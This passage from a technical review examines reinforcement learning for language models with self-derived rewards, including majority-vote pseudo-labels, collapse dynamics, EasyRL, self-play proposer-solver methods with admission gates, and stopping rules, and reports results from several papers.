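A wrong forecast in METIS deprives the model of some useful practice, but a program still checks every rollout against a reference answer. The 2010 algorithm also relied on given answers. Some newer methods have no reference answers. They sample several rollouts on a problem, take the most frequent answer as a pseudo-label, and reward the rollouts that match it. This is a self-consistency reward, whereas a grounded reward depends on something outside the model, such as a reference answer. A self-consistency reward can reinforce a mistake that most rollouts share, as in the sum-of-primes example.

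Majority voting is an attractive source of labels because it needs only the rollouts that GRPO generates anyway. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliable reference answers get harder to obtain as models approach expert level.

### Confirmation bias in image classifiers

Pseudo-labels come from research on training sets in which only some examples have labels. A classifier first learns from the labeled examples, then predicts the classes of the others and trains on its predictions as if they were labels. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) describe confirmation bias, in which the classifier fits its own wrong predictions, grows more certain of them and becomes harder to correct.

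On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the team gave a network 500 labeled images and more than 40,000 unlabeled ones. Plain pseudo-labeling had an error of 52.4%. The team then tried mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images with their labels blended in the same proportion. They also set a minimum of 16 labeled images in every batch of 100, up from about one. Mixup alone reduced the error to 32.1%, the labeled minimum alone to 35.1%, and the two together to 13.7%. With 4,000 labels instead of 500, plain pseudo-labeling had an error of 11.4%, so the bias did much less damage when the network had more outside information.

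Arazo and colleagues also penalized the network for putting every image in the same class, which networks tend to do early in training, when most of their predictions are wrong. Language models that train on their own majority votes can end up in a similar state.

### Three votes on two answers

A small calculation shows how rewarding the majority answer changes a model. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is its only parameter. A may be right or wrong, so $p$ is not the pass rate. The program samples three answers and gives a reward of 1 to each answer in the majority. Rewarding an A pushes $z$ up in proportion to $1-p$, and rewarding a B pushes it down in proportion to $p$.

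Take any one of the three answers. With probability $p$ it is A, and it then earns the reward unless both of the others are B, so with probability $1-(1-p)^2$. With probability $1-p$ it is B, and it then earns the reward with probability $1-p^2$. The expected push on $z$ is therefore

$$p(1-p)\big[1-(1-p)^2\big]-(1-p)p\big[1-p^2\big]=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives this formula and uses it to build a theory of collapse. The table compares the formula with the push from a reference answer, which is $p(1-p)$ if A is correct.

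| Probability of A | Push from a majority of three | Push if A is the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.072 | +0.090 |
| 0.6 | +0.048 | +0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.250 |
| 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.240 |
| 0.1 | −0.072 | +0.090 |

Training on a reference answer always moves the model toward A, while training on the vote moves it toward whichever answer it already favors. Under the vote, a model that gives the correct answer 40% of the time will, on average, give it less and less often. With three votes, GRPO's scoring of rollouts multiplies every value in the middle column by about 1.41, which changes how fast the model moves but not the direction.

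Training a model on its own answers doesn't necessarily push it toward any particular answer. If the program rewarded all three answers regardless of the vote, the expected push would be $p(1-p)-(1-p)p=0$. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, tested the general form of this argument on Qwen3-1.7B. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and then trained on its answers, with no vote and no reward. The randomness of its answers (entropy per token) still fell by 60% over four rounds. They traced the drop to two common settings, fitting each answer twice and never sampling the least likely tokens. In a single run without either setting, the randomness stayed constant. With majority voting, the push comes from the reward itself, so changing these settings wouldn't remove it.

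Most real problems have many possible answers, and the model's most probable answer may have a probability far below one half. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of that answer toward 1, whether or not it is correct. Assuming that the most probable answer never changes and that every update makes some progress, He and colleagues prove a similar result. In an idealized version, each round produces the model that best balances the reward against a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the previous model. The odds of the most probable answer then grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ per round. With $\beta=1$, an answer with a probability of 0.40 would rise to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 in three rounds.

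They checked this by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step so that chance hardly affected the vote. The leading answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the vote and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

### The labels are worst where there is most to learn

Most selection rules for GRPO favor problems that the model solves about half the time. Without reference answers, a program can't measure the pass rate, and the obvious substitute is the share of rollouts that agree with the most common answer. A rule that favors an even split will then pick the problems with the least reliable pseudo-labels. If a model gives the right answer 55% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote over eight rollouts (with ties broken at random) picks the wrong answer 39% of the time. If the model gives the two answers equally often, the updates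 toward each answer cancel on average, so chance decides which one gets ahead, and later votes reinforce it.

Near-unanimous votes usually give better labels but teach less, because the rewards hardly vary. They can also reflect a shared mistake.

Choosing high-agreement problems seems to delay the damage. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) tested this by training a model on only the third of the DAPO problems on which the votes agreed most. The model kept improving for three epochs and reached about the same accuracy as ordinary reinforcement learning with reference answers on the full dataset. Choosing the easiest third by true pass rate, which requires reference answers, also prevented the decline. This is encouraging for self-paced selection because votes alone were enough to find problems on which voting was fairly safe.

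The strategy depends on confidence remaining a good sign of correctness, which it may not. In the standard five-round loop that Sumit and colleagues ran, accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%, but accuracy among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. They also tried keeping only the more confident half of the answers in each round. Measured from a calibrated starting point, the model's average confidence ended 4.6 percentage points above its accuracy, whereas training on a random half left the two almost equal. The result for the confident half comes from a single run, but it suggests that filtering by confidence can make confidence a less reliable sign of correctness.

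### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues ran the broadest set of experiments on self-derived rewards. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems with majority-vote rewards. On three competition benchmarks, it at first matched and sometimes beat the same model trained with reference answers. Later its accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. A lasting fall in true accuracy like this, which often doesn't show in the training reward, is called collapse.

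They also tested four rewards for the model's confidence in its own text, which fail in different ways:

- Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because every extra token multiplies the probability by another number below 1.
- Two rewards for low entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict.
- Self-certainty, which rewards the model for being far from indifferent between possible next tokens, declined slowly, as majority voting did.

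Tuning the temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and penalty for moving away from the starting model changed when the decline came, but performance eventually fell under nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four epochs.

The starting model mattered a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and for Qwen2.5-1.5B the share of rewards that matched the truth was near zero by step 200. For a third model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen that had already had supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, the share stayed above 80% throughout the run. He et al. call the rise and fall universal, but this run didn't show the fall, so the pattern may depend on the model.

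Other teams have seen the same pattern. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy rose briefly under majority voting, then collapsed to zero. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions ended up giving 0 as its final answer to every question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then answered 0. Because all its rollouts gave the same answer, it earned the full reward.

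Using one of the entropy rewards, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. In 22 cases, the model only became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### Small datasets and wrong majorities

He et al. trained on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Unexpectedly, the runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results at 32 and 512 problems each held across three random seeds. Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, which stayed stable, but about 38 times in the set of 512 and only about once in the largest.

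Their explanation is that a small set changes the model only locally, so it memorizes a few answers without changing its general behavior. The model trained on 32 problems ended up only about half as far from its starting point as the one trained on 512, which supports this. The votes on 32 problems also soon become unanimous, which probably helps because GRPO then has almost nothing left to reinforce.

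They then picked 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and made up over 40% of the total. At most one or two of the 32 pseudo-labels were right at a few early training steps, and none were right after step 100. The model still improved on two competition benchmarks that it had not trained on.

The model can't have learned correct answers from these labels. More likely, training it to give its most common answer more often on the training problems had the same effect on other problems, which raises accuracy wherever that answer is right. For example, a model that gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest over dozens of wrong ones becomes more accurate when it gives its most common answer more often. Some of the early gain may also come from learning to present answers in the expected format, an explanation that He and colleagues cite from earlier work.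 *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists other possibilities, including test problems that the model had already seen in earlier training, and says that it is still unsettled when training without labels works. A better test score is therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-labels were right.

### Why every problem can end up with the same answer

The single-problem calculation explains why a model becomes more certain, but not why it would answer 0 to everything or why adding problems makes this worse. If training on each problem reinforced only the model's most likely answer to that problem, different problems would keep different answers. Ding argues that the cause is a shared direction in the parameters, meaning any change that moves the answers to all problems the same way, such as a preference for a particular number or format.

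In Ding's simplest model, there are $N$ problems with two possible answers each, and the parameter $z$ of problem $i$ has two parts:

$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Only problem $i$ changes $u_i$, but every problem changes $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly $v$ affects each answer.

Suppose half the problems give A a probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. Their pushes on $v$ are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel. Now suppose a random nudge to $v$ raises the probabilities to 0.62 and 0.42. The pushes become about +0.057 and −0.039, so $v$ moves further toward A and raises all the probabilities again. If the problems had started at 0.9 and 0.1, the same nudge would have led to pushes of about +0.069 and −0.075, and $v$ would have moved back. With three votes, the nudge grows as long as the probabilities lie between 0.21 and 0.79.

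The outcome depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter carries it toward certainty, and once the problems are certain enough, the shared nudge dies away. But $u_i$ changes only when problem $i$ comes up, while $v$ changes at every step. With 32 problems per step, a problem comes up at every step if there are 32 in the dataset, and about once every 31 steps if there are 1,000. A larger dataset leaves the problems undecided for longer, which gives the nudge more time to grow. Ding's estimate of the critical number of problems is

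$$N_c\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the chance nudge, $F_0$ is the push on each problem at the start and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Collapse comes sooner if the shared direction is strong or if the model starts out undecided, since $F_0$ is then small.

Simulations of the model agree well with the formula. With $\lambda=0.1$ and starting probabilities of about 0.62 and 0.38, the critical number was 536. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%, and above it, accuracy fell to 50% while the vote reward approached 1. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60. Populations that started outside the unstable range never collapsed, even in much longer runs. The real language model collapsed at 512 problems, which is close to 536, but the match means little because Ding chose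 $\lambda$ and did not measure it in a language model.

The second test used a very small transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. In each of 924 runs, it trained briefly on correct labels and then on majority votes alone. One version subtracted its output for the swapped halves from its output for the original order, so no parameter could favor the same answer for every input. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs without a shared direction, but in 335 of 336 runs when Ding added a strong shared bias. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse, at least in a network of this kind.

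The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. For each combination of network, settings and dataset size, Ding used measurements of the initial network to predict whether most runs would collapse. The predictions were right in 71% of cases, compared with 73% for predicting collapse every time. They ranked the runs by risk fairly well but underestimated how often collapse happened. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth of the shared nudge, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The errors arise partly because training changes how strongly the problems affect one another, which the theory treats as fixed.

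Ding tried to stop the small transformer from giving one answer to everything by rewarding it for using both answers equally often. The reward resembled the penalty that Arazo's team used against putting every image in one class. The transformer did stop giving a single answer, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another rule unrelated to the task.

Ding suggests training first on problems the model is already confident about, but hasn't tested this and ran no experiments on pretrained language models. The earlier result with the highest-agreement third of the DAPO problems fits the idea. That third still contained several thousand problems, far more than the 512 at which collapse appeared in the other experiments, so its small size probably doesn't explain why training stayed stable.

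### EasyRL: a few labeled problems and many guesses

A self-paced method can keep some reference answers and use pseudo-labels only for the rest. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, a different team from DAPO's, take this approach with EasyRL. They started with 20,000 mathematics problems rated for difficulty. The 2,000 labeled ones had ratings from 3 to 4.5, and the 18,000 unlabeled ones had ratings from 5 to 10. The method works as follows:

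1. Train the model on the labeled problems with GRPO.
2. Have the model answer each unlabeled problem twice. If the two answers match, use that answer as the pseudo-label.
3. From the problems with conflicting answers, take the 30% with the lowest uncertainty. Show the model its own answers and ask it to pick the correct one or solve the problem again. Use the result as the pseudo-label.
4. Train on the labeled problems and the new pseudo-labeled ones together, then return to step 2 with the problems that are left.

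As in the 2010 algorithm, the training set expands from easy to hard as the model improves, but a problem is added when the model's answers to it agree with each other rather than with a given answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The second and last columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Round | Unlabeled problems left | New pseudo-labels | Reported accuracy of pseudo-labels | Labeled share of the training set |
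|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | 7,483 | 32% | 21% |
| 2 | 10,517 | 4,078 | 25% | 33% |
| 3 | 6,439 | 2,284 | 14% | 47% |

Yu's team instead emphasizes that the model's accuracy on all 18,000 unlabeled problems, which it answered again in each round, rose from 32% to 37% and then 38%. The model was improving, but the problems left without a pseudo-label were increasingly the ones it got wrong. The paper doesn't make clear whether the percentages in the table refer to the new pseudo-labels alone or to all the problems left. Even on the second, more favorable reading, the model correctly answered only about 885 of the 6,439 problems left in the third round, so at most 39% of the 2,284 new pseudo-labels could have been right.

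The results are nevertheless good. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO, 2,000 labels | EasyRL, round 1 | EasyRL, round 2 | EasyRL, round 3 | GRPO, 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 38.6 | 40.3 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 38.5 | 43.3 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.4 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 23.9 | 24.9 | not reported |

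EasyRL beat GRPO on all three models when both used the same 2,000 labels. The evidence that it also beats GRPO trained with all 20,000 labels is weaker. Each model answered every test problem only once, and the average gives the 30 AIME problems as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. On the smallest model, EasyRL's lead comes entirely from solving four AIME problems instead of one. Training with all the labels did better on three of the other four benchmarks and tied on the last. Six more problems solved on the two smallest benchmarks account for nearly all of the 7-billion-parameter model's gain in the third round.

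Scores on science questions also rose, but the smallest model's gain is hard to interpret. Its score went from 1.5% to 19.4% on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, so much of the gain probably came from giving answers in a readable form.

EasyRL may avoid drifting, even with so many wrong labels, partly because its pseudo-labels stay fixed while the model trains on them. A model that answers 0 to everything would match few of these labels, whereas in ordinary majority voting it would earn the full reward because the label changes with its answers. Many of the wrong labels may also do little harm, because GRPO learns nothing from a label that none of the model's rollouts match. A wrong label is still dangerous if the model often gives the same wrong answer, because some rollouts will match it and be rewarded.

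The labeled problems are also included in every round, and their share of the training set grows from 21% to 47% as the pseudo-labels get worse. They work much like the minimum number of labeled images per batch in CIFAR-10. The method doesn't seem to need many of them, since with only 200 it still scored 38.2% on the smallest model and 47.4% on the 7-billion-parameter one.

The published comparisons only partly show which features matter. When the team replaced the selected pseudo-labels with unsupervised reinforcement learning right after the first stage, average accuracy, which here includes science, fell by 5.3 points on the smaller Qwen model and 3.9 on the larger. Skipping the first stage lowered it by 2.0 and 3.5 points. No run removed either of the two most plausible safeguards, which are keeping the labeled problems in the later rounds and holding the pseudo-labels fixed during training.

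Yu and colleagues also extended training on the smallest model to five rounds. Average accuracy fell from 40.4% after the fourth round to 39.5% after the fifth, which they think may be due to accumulated errors in the pseudo-labels. But the whole drop comes from two fewer correct answers on a 40-problem benchmark, and accuracy on MATH500 was still rising. Five rounds are too few to tell whether the labeled problems and fixed pseudo-labels prevent drift or only postpone it.

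## Self-written tasks and the gate that admits them

In EasyRL, the model guessed the answers to problems that people had written. In self-play, the model writes the problems too. A proposer writes tasks, a solver answers them, and reinforcement learning trains both, often as one model in two roles. In principle, the proposer can keep supplying tasks on the competence frontier as the solver improves. But nobody has checked that these tasks make sense, so self-play usually needs an admission gate, a filter for which tasks enter the training pool.

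### One model and a Python interpreter

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles and used a Python interpreter to check its work. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program that reverses a list turns the input [1, 2, 3] into [3, 2, 1]. The solver has to supply a missing part. It predicts the output, finds an input that produces a given output, or works out the program. One round goes as follows:

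1. The model sees a few of its earlier tasks and writes a new one that should differ from them.
2. Python runs the proposed program and rejects the task if it fails. For an output-prediction task, this run also produces the reference answer.
3. The model attempts the task several times, and Python checks each attempt.
4. Rewards for proposing and for solving update the same model.

The proposer's reward is $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of successful attempts, except that it earns nothing if all or none succeed. Zhao and colleagues describe this as favoring moderately difficult tasks, but a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and a half-solved one only 0.5. Chance pulls the target back toward the middle, because very hard tasks often produce no correct answer at all. With eight attempts and a true pass rate of $p$, the expected reward is

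$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8,$$

which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26. The proposer therefore aims for harder tasks than a rule based on $p(1-p)$ would.

The method needs no outside problems. Larger models gained more from it. Average scores on coding and mathematics rose by 5.7 points for code models with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for those with 7 billion and 13.2 points for those with 14 billion.

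### Agreement in place of correctness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the interpreter. They started a proposer and a solver as two copies of the same model and had the proposer write mathematics questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If $a$ is the share of the ten answers that agree with it, the proposer earns

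$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-2\left|a-\tfrac12\right|-\frac{|C|}{B}\right).$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $|C|$ is the number in the same cluster of similarly worded questions. Before the penalty for repetition, a question scores 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 if eight agree and 0 if all ten do. If a quarter of the batch consists of near-copies of one another, the penalty lowers each one's score by 0.25.

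In each round, Huang and colleagues first train the proposer against a fixed solver. The proposer then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times and trains on the questions for which three to seven of those answers agreed.

When the most common answer is correct, $a$ is simply the pass rate, and the reward leads the proposer to the competence frontier. Otherwise the reward can be misleading. A question that the solver always gets wrong in the same way has full agreement, so it looks too easy. A question with two possible readings may split the answers evenly and earn the maximum reward. The reward also favors questions with split votes, which have the least reliable pseudo-labels. In R-Zero, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

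On Qwen3-4B-Base, the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks still rose from 42.6 to 49.9 in three rounds. But a solver that practiced on questions from an untrained proposer reached 45.0. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 48.6 before training, 52.1 with the untrained proposer and 53.7 with the trained one. About two thirds of the larger model's gain therefore didn't depend on training the proposer to find the frontier.

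The gains also didn't last. In a longer run, the 4-billion-parameter model peaked at 49.1 after the third round and fell to 46.5 after the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round.

### Trivial, ambiguous and copied tasks

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), concludes that self-written tasks are useful only while they remain diverse, solvable and relevant. Researchers have seen proposers write tasks that are repetitive, unsolvable, irrelevant or too easy.

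Tasks can become too easy because the proposer stops adapting. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) trained a proposer to write open-ended questions about documents. When the proposer was frozen after the first round, the solver's average score on the proposer's tasks rose to 0.71 by the third round, compared with 0.48 when the proposer kept training. Kwan, Gema and colleagues call the later tasks trivially easy, which is a little strong for a score of 0.71, but the solver did learn less from them. It gained 0.8 points on outside benchmarks after the first round, compared with 3.4 when the proposer kept training.

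In the experiments in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the proposer wrote some ambiguous tasks. These were Python programs whose output depended on side effects, the display of decimal numbers or random choices inside Python itself. For example, Python can print the same set of words in a different order each time it runs a program, so no solver can reliably predict the output.

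In one theorem-proving experiment in *CompassPlay* (2026), the proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. By the 75th iteration, 96% of the theorems eligible for a reward were close copies of the ones it had seen. In an audit of one checkpoint, 77.5% were identical except for the names. Copying also seems to be a risk in R-Zero, where removing the penalty for repetition lowered the average mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8.

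### Seven runs with and without a gate

Pu and colleagues tested how much the gate matters by training Qwen3-4B-Base, with and without it, to predict what Python programs print. The model was right 14% of the time before training. The gate ran each proposed program twice and admitted it only if both runs succeeded and gave the same output. With the gate off, any proposal in a readable format entered the pool.

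They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earned 1 for matching Python's output and 0 otherwise. Under a self-consistency reward, each answer earned the share of the solver's 16 answers that matched it, so an answer given 12 times earned 0.75. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's pass rate, which was measured against Python's output if the proposer was grounded and against the proposer's own claimed output if it wasn't.

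They then repeated the runs on a deterministic twin task, which uses a small artificial language of 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid expression in the language has exactly one value. The untrained model scored about 0.53 on this task.

| Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
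| Grounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Ungrounded | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Ungrounded | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, training succeeded with the gate and failed completely without it, under every reward tested. The twin results are less clear-cut because the gains with the gate are only about two standard errors. Each score comes from 150 test expressions and has a standard error of about 0.04.

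Without the gate, a grounded reward failed in Python because some of the "correct" outputs weren't reproducible. The solver could reason perfectly about a program and still not match the output that Python happened to print. As such programs filled the pool, the reward became a worse measure of the quality of the solver's answers. The proposer's reward probably added to the problem. Pu and colleagues define it without Absolute Zero's exception for tasks that the solver never solves, so an unpredictable program receives the maximum reward.

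The twin language can't express ambiguous programs, so its interpreter already does the job that the gate does in Python. A grounded solver kept its initial ability in the twin language without a gate but didn't clearly improve.

With the self-consistency reward and the gate off, the solver collapsed toward a shared answer in both languages. Majority voting can cause this drift. In Python, the solver's answers agreed almost completely within about 200 steps, and almost all were wrong.

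The gate checks the program and not the solver's answers, so it is less obvious why it prevented this. He and colleagues had seen majority voting collapse on mathematics problems written by people, which should pass any reasonable validity test. One possible reason for the difference is that Pu and colleagues trained for up to 700 steps with only 8 tasks in each, while He and colleagues used 32 problems per step. A longer run behind the gate might also have collapsed. The experiment shows that a gate was enough for this task and amount of training, but not that it makes a self-consistency reward safe in general.

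### Better tasks, faster collapse

Without the gate, a solver with a self-consistency reward collapsed sooner when its proposer was grounded. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to the grounded proposer's cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver's answers converge more quickly. Because the solver is rewarded only for agreement among its own answers, faster convergence doesn't mean the answers are better.

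The evidence for this explanation is weak because it rests on how quickly two Python runs collapsed, and both ended near zero. On the twin task, the solver ended at 0.38 with the grounded proposer and 0.18 with the ungrounded one, so the grounded proposer seems to have done less damage there. Pu and colleagues also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which fits poorly with the idea that clean tasks speed up collapse.

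Their main conclusion is that the gate matters more than the reward. The gate supplies some outside evidence, so this doesn't mean that a model can manage without any. Python determines whether a program runs and repeats its output, and the model can't change that by agreeing with itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement tends to be stronger where the checks are stronger, with formal verification at the strong end and a model's assessment of itself at the weak end. Even with the gate in place, the solver that Python graded reached 0.71, compared with 0.67 for the solvers that relied on agreement.

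### Letting 5% of failed tasks through

Pu and colleagues next loosened the gate so that each task that failed the check had a fixed probability of entering the pool. Every valid task still entered. They used the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency reward.

With a 5% leak, the solver's accuracy on new Python programs barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. But the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44, so the solver was becoming much more consistent than it was correct. Test accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, then fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak.

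The collapse took longer to show up on a broader test. On a mixture that also included other kinds of tasks, the model with the 40% leak scored 0.329, slightly above its initial 0.313, even though it could no longer do the task it was training on. Averaging over many benchmarks can hide this kind of failure.

Starting with a strict gate didn't make a later leak safe. In another run, Pu and colleagues introduced the 5% leak after 150 steps. The model kept up with the strictly gated one until step 400, but by step 450 its accuracy was 0.420, against 0.674 with the strict gate. Oddly, the late leak did more harm than the same leak from the beginning, though with one run of each, the difference could be chance. Still, a run can look normal for 250 steps after the gate starts leaking.

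Late in training, the strict gate admitted fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks to the pool. With both rewards grounded, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved slowly on old tasks until about step 440, and then stalled. Loosening the gate didn't help, and Pu and colleagues suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

### Stopping when a round adds nothing new

A drop in accuracy is a late sign that self-play has run out of useful tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, look for an earlier one in the text that the proposer and solver produce. Their method, ATRI, works as follows:

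1. After each round, train a small language model with 160 million parameters on that round's questions and answers.
2. Measure the small model's average loss per token on the same round and on the next one.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second. The difference is the information gain of the new round.
4. Stop once the gain has been below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

If the small model has a loss of 1.0 on the old round and 1.4 on the new one, the gain is 0.4. A gain near zero means that the small model predicts the new text as easily as the old. If it fits the old round perfectly, the gain is

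$$C_t=\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of the text in round $t$. The KL divergence measures how far this distribution has moved from the previous one, and the entropy $H$ measures how varied the text is. A gain of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that nothing changed. New but more repetitive text can also produce it, because the two effects can cancel. The measure also ignores correctness, so a round of nonsense could look highly informative.

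In a 15-round run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain reached zero at round 3, and accuracy peaked at 43.0% in round 4 before falling to 28.9% by round 15. The paper first calls this run R-Zero but later describes it as a bare loop without task selection that checked answers against reference answers. R-Zero itself peaked at round 9.

The solver's performance declined in the bare loop even though the loop had reference answers. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems the solver got right at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the average number of different correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

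Wang and colleagues applied the stopping rule to this run and to five other methods, including STaR, which trains a model on its own filtered answers; SPIN, an earlier form of self-play; and R-Diverse, which discourages repetitive questions. The numbers in parentheses are rounds.

| Method | Accuracy at round 15 | With the stopping rule | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 28.9 | 43.0 (4) | 43.0 (4) |
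| STaR | 36.4 | 44.9 (6) | 45.4 (9) |
| SPIN | 37.4 | 46.6 (6) | 47.6 (7) |
| Absolute Zero | 41.6 | 47.2 (7) | 48.3 (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.3 | 47.9 (8) | 48.7 (9) |
| R-Diverse | 45.5 | 48.4 (7) | 49.9 (8) |
| Average | 39.0 | 46.3 | 47.2 |

All six methods declined, and the rule avoided most of the loss. But stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved did slightly better, averaging 47.0, so the information gain is mainly useful when no such problems are available. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, stopping every run after six or seven rounds.

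The alarm's timing depends on whether the small model was trained on the same subject as the loop's current tasks. When the researchers switched the loop from mathematics to programming but kept the small model from the mathematics rounds, the alarm came two rounds after the peak. When they retrained the small model on the first programming round, the alarm came one round before the peak.

ATRI can also bring in outside problems once the gain runs out. It trains one small model on the questions the solver got right and another on those it got wrong, then picks new problems that look more like the failures. This added 2.1 points to the full method's average mathematics score.

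### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

Outside problems can also guide what the proposer writes. *CompassPlay* rewards tasks that should help the solver on a set of reference problems, whereas a reward for difficulty doesn't measure how much a task helps with other problems.

The method estimates this help from gradients, much as Ding and Ye did for levels of difficulty. Let $g$ be the gradient of the solver's loss on a verified solution to the new task, and $g_{\text{ref}}$ the gradient on the reference solutions. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

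$$r=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

The reward is close to 1 if the gradients of the task and the reference problems point in nearly the same direction, and negative if they point in opposing directions. Dividing by the gradients' lengths stops the proposer from increasing its reward just by writing tasks with large gradients. Only tasks on the competence frontier can receive this reward.

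The main experiment used the Absolute Zero setup with a 7-billion-parameter code model. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems, which the proposer never saw. The scores are averages over three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, taken late in training.

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| None, only the solver's reward | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
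| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 | 71 |
| Progress on reference problems | 58.4 | 50.4 | 95 |

Most of the improvement came without any reward for the proposer. Rewarding difficulty added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, although the version without a proposer reward ran only once. Rewarding progress added another 1.5 points in coding and 2.7 in mathematics. The coding gain is fairly solid, but the mathematics gain is less certain because the scores varied so much across the three runs.

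The gradients also take time to compute. When both methods had used 69 GPU-hours, the gradient-based method led the difficulty reward by only 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with SOAR, which measures progress directly by training copies of the solver on groups of tasks and testing them on reference problems. SOAR used 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps and ended with lower scores than the untrained model in both subjects. This was a single run of a reimplementation that differed from the original in five ways, so it is better evidence of how much compute direct measurement takes than of how well it works.

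A reference that isn't independent of the proposer can encourage copying. In the theorem-proving experiment, the reference was the solver's own proof of the theorem the proposer had just seen. The proposer could easily get a matching gradient by copying that theorem, which explains the renamed copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed kept close copies below 0.5% from iteration 60 onward.

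With that correction, the solver needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to prove as many theorems as it had with the difficulty reward after 150 iterations. When both methods ran for 150 iterations, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 theorems with the correction, only 21 more than the 2,010 it proved with the difficulty reward. Each method was run once.

### Tasks that no program can check

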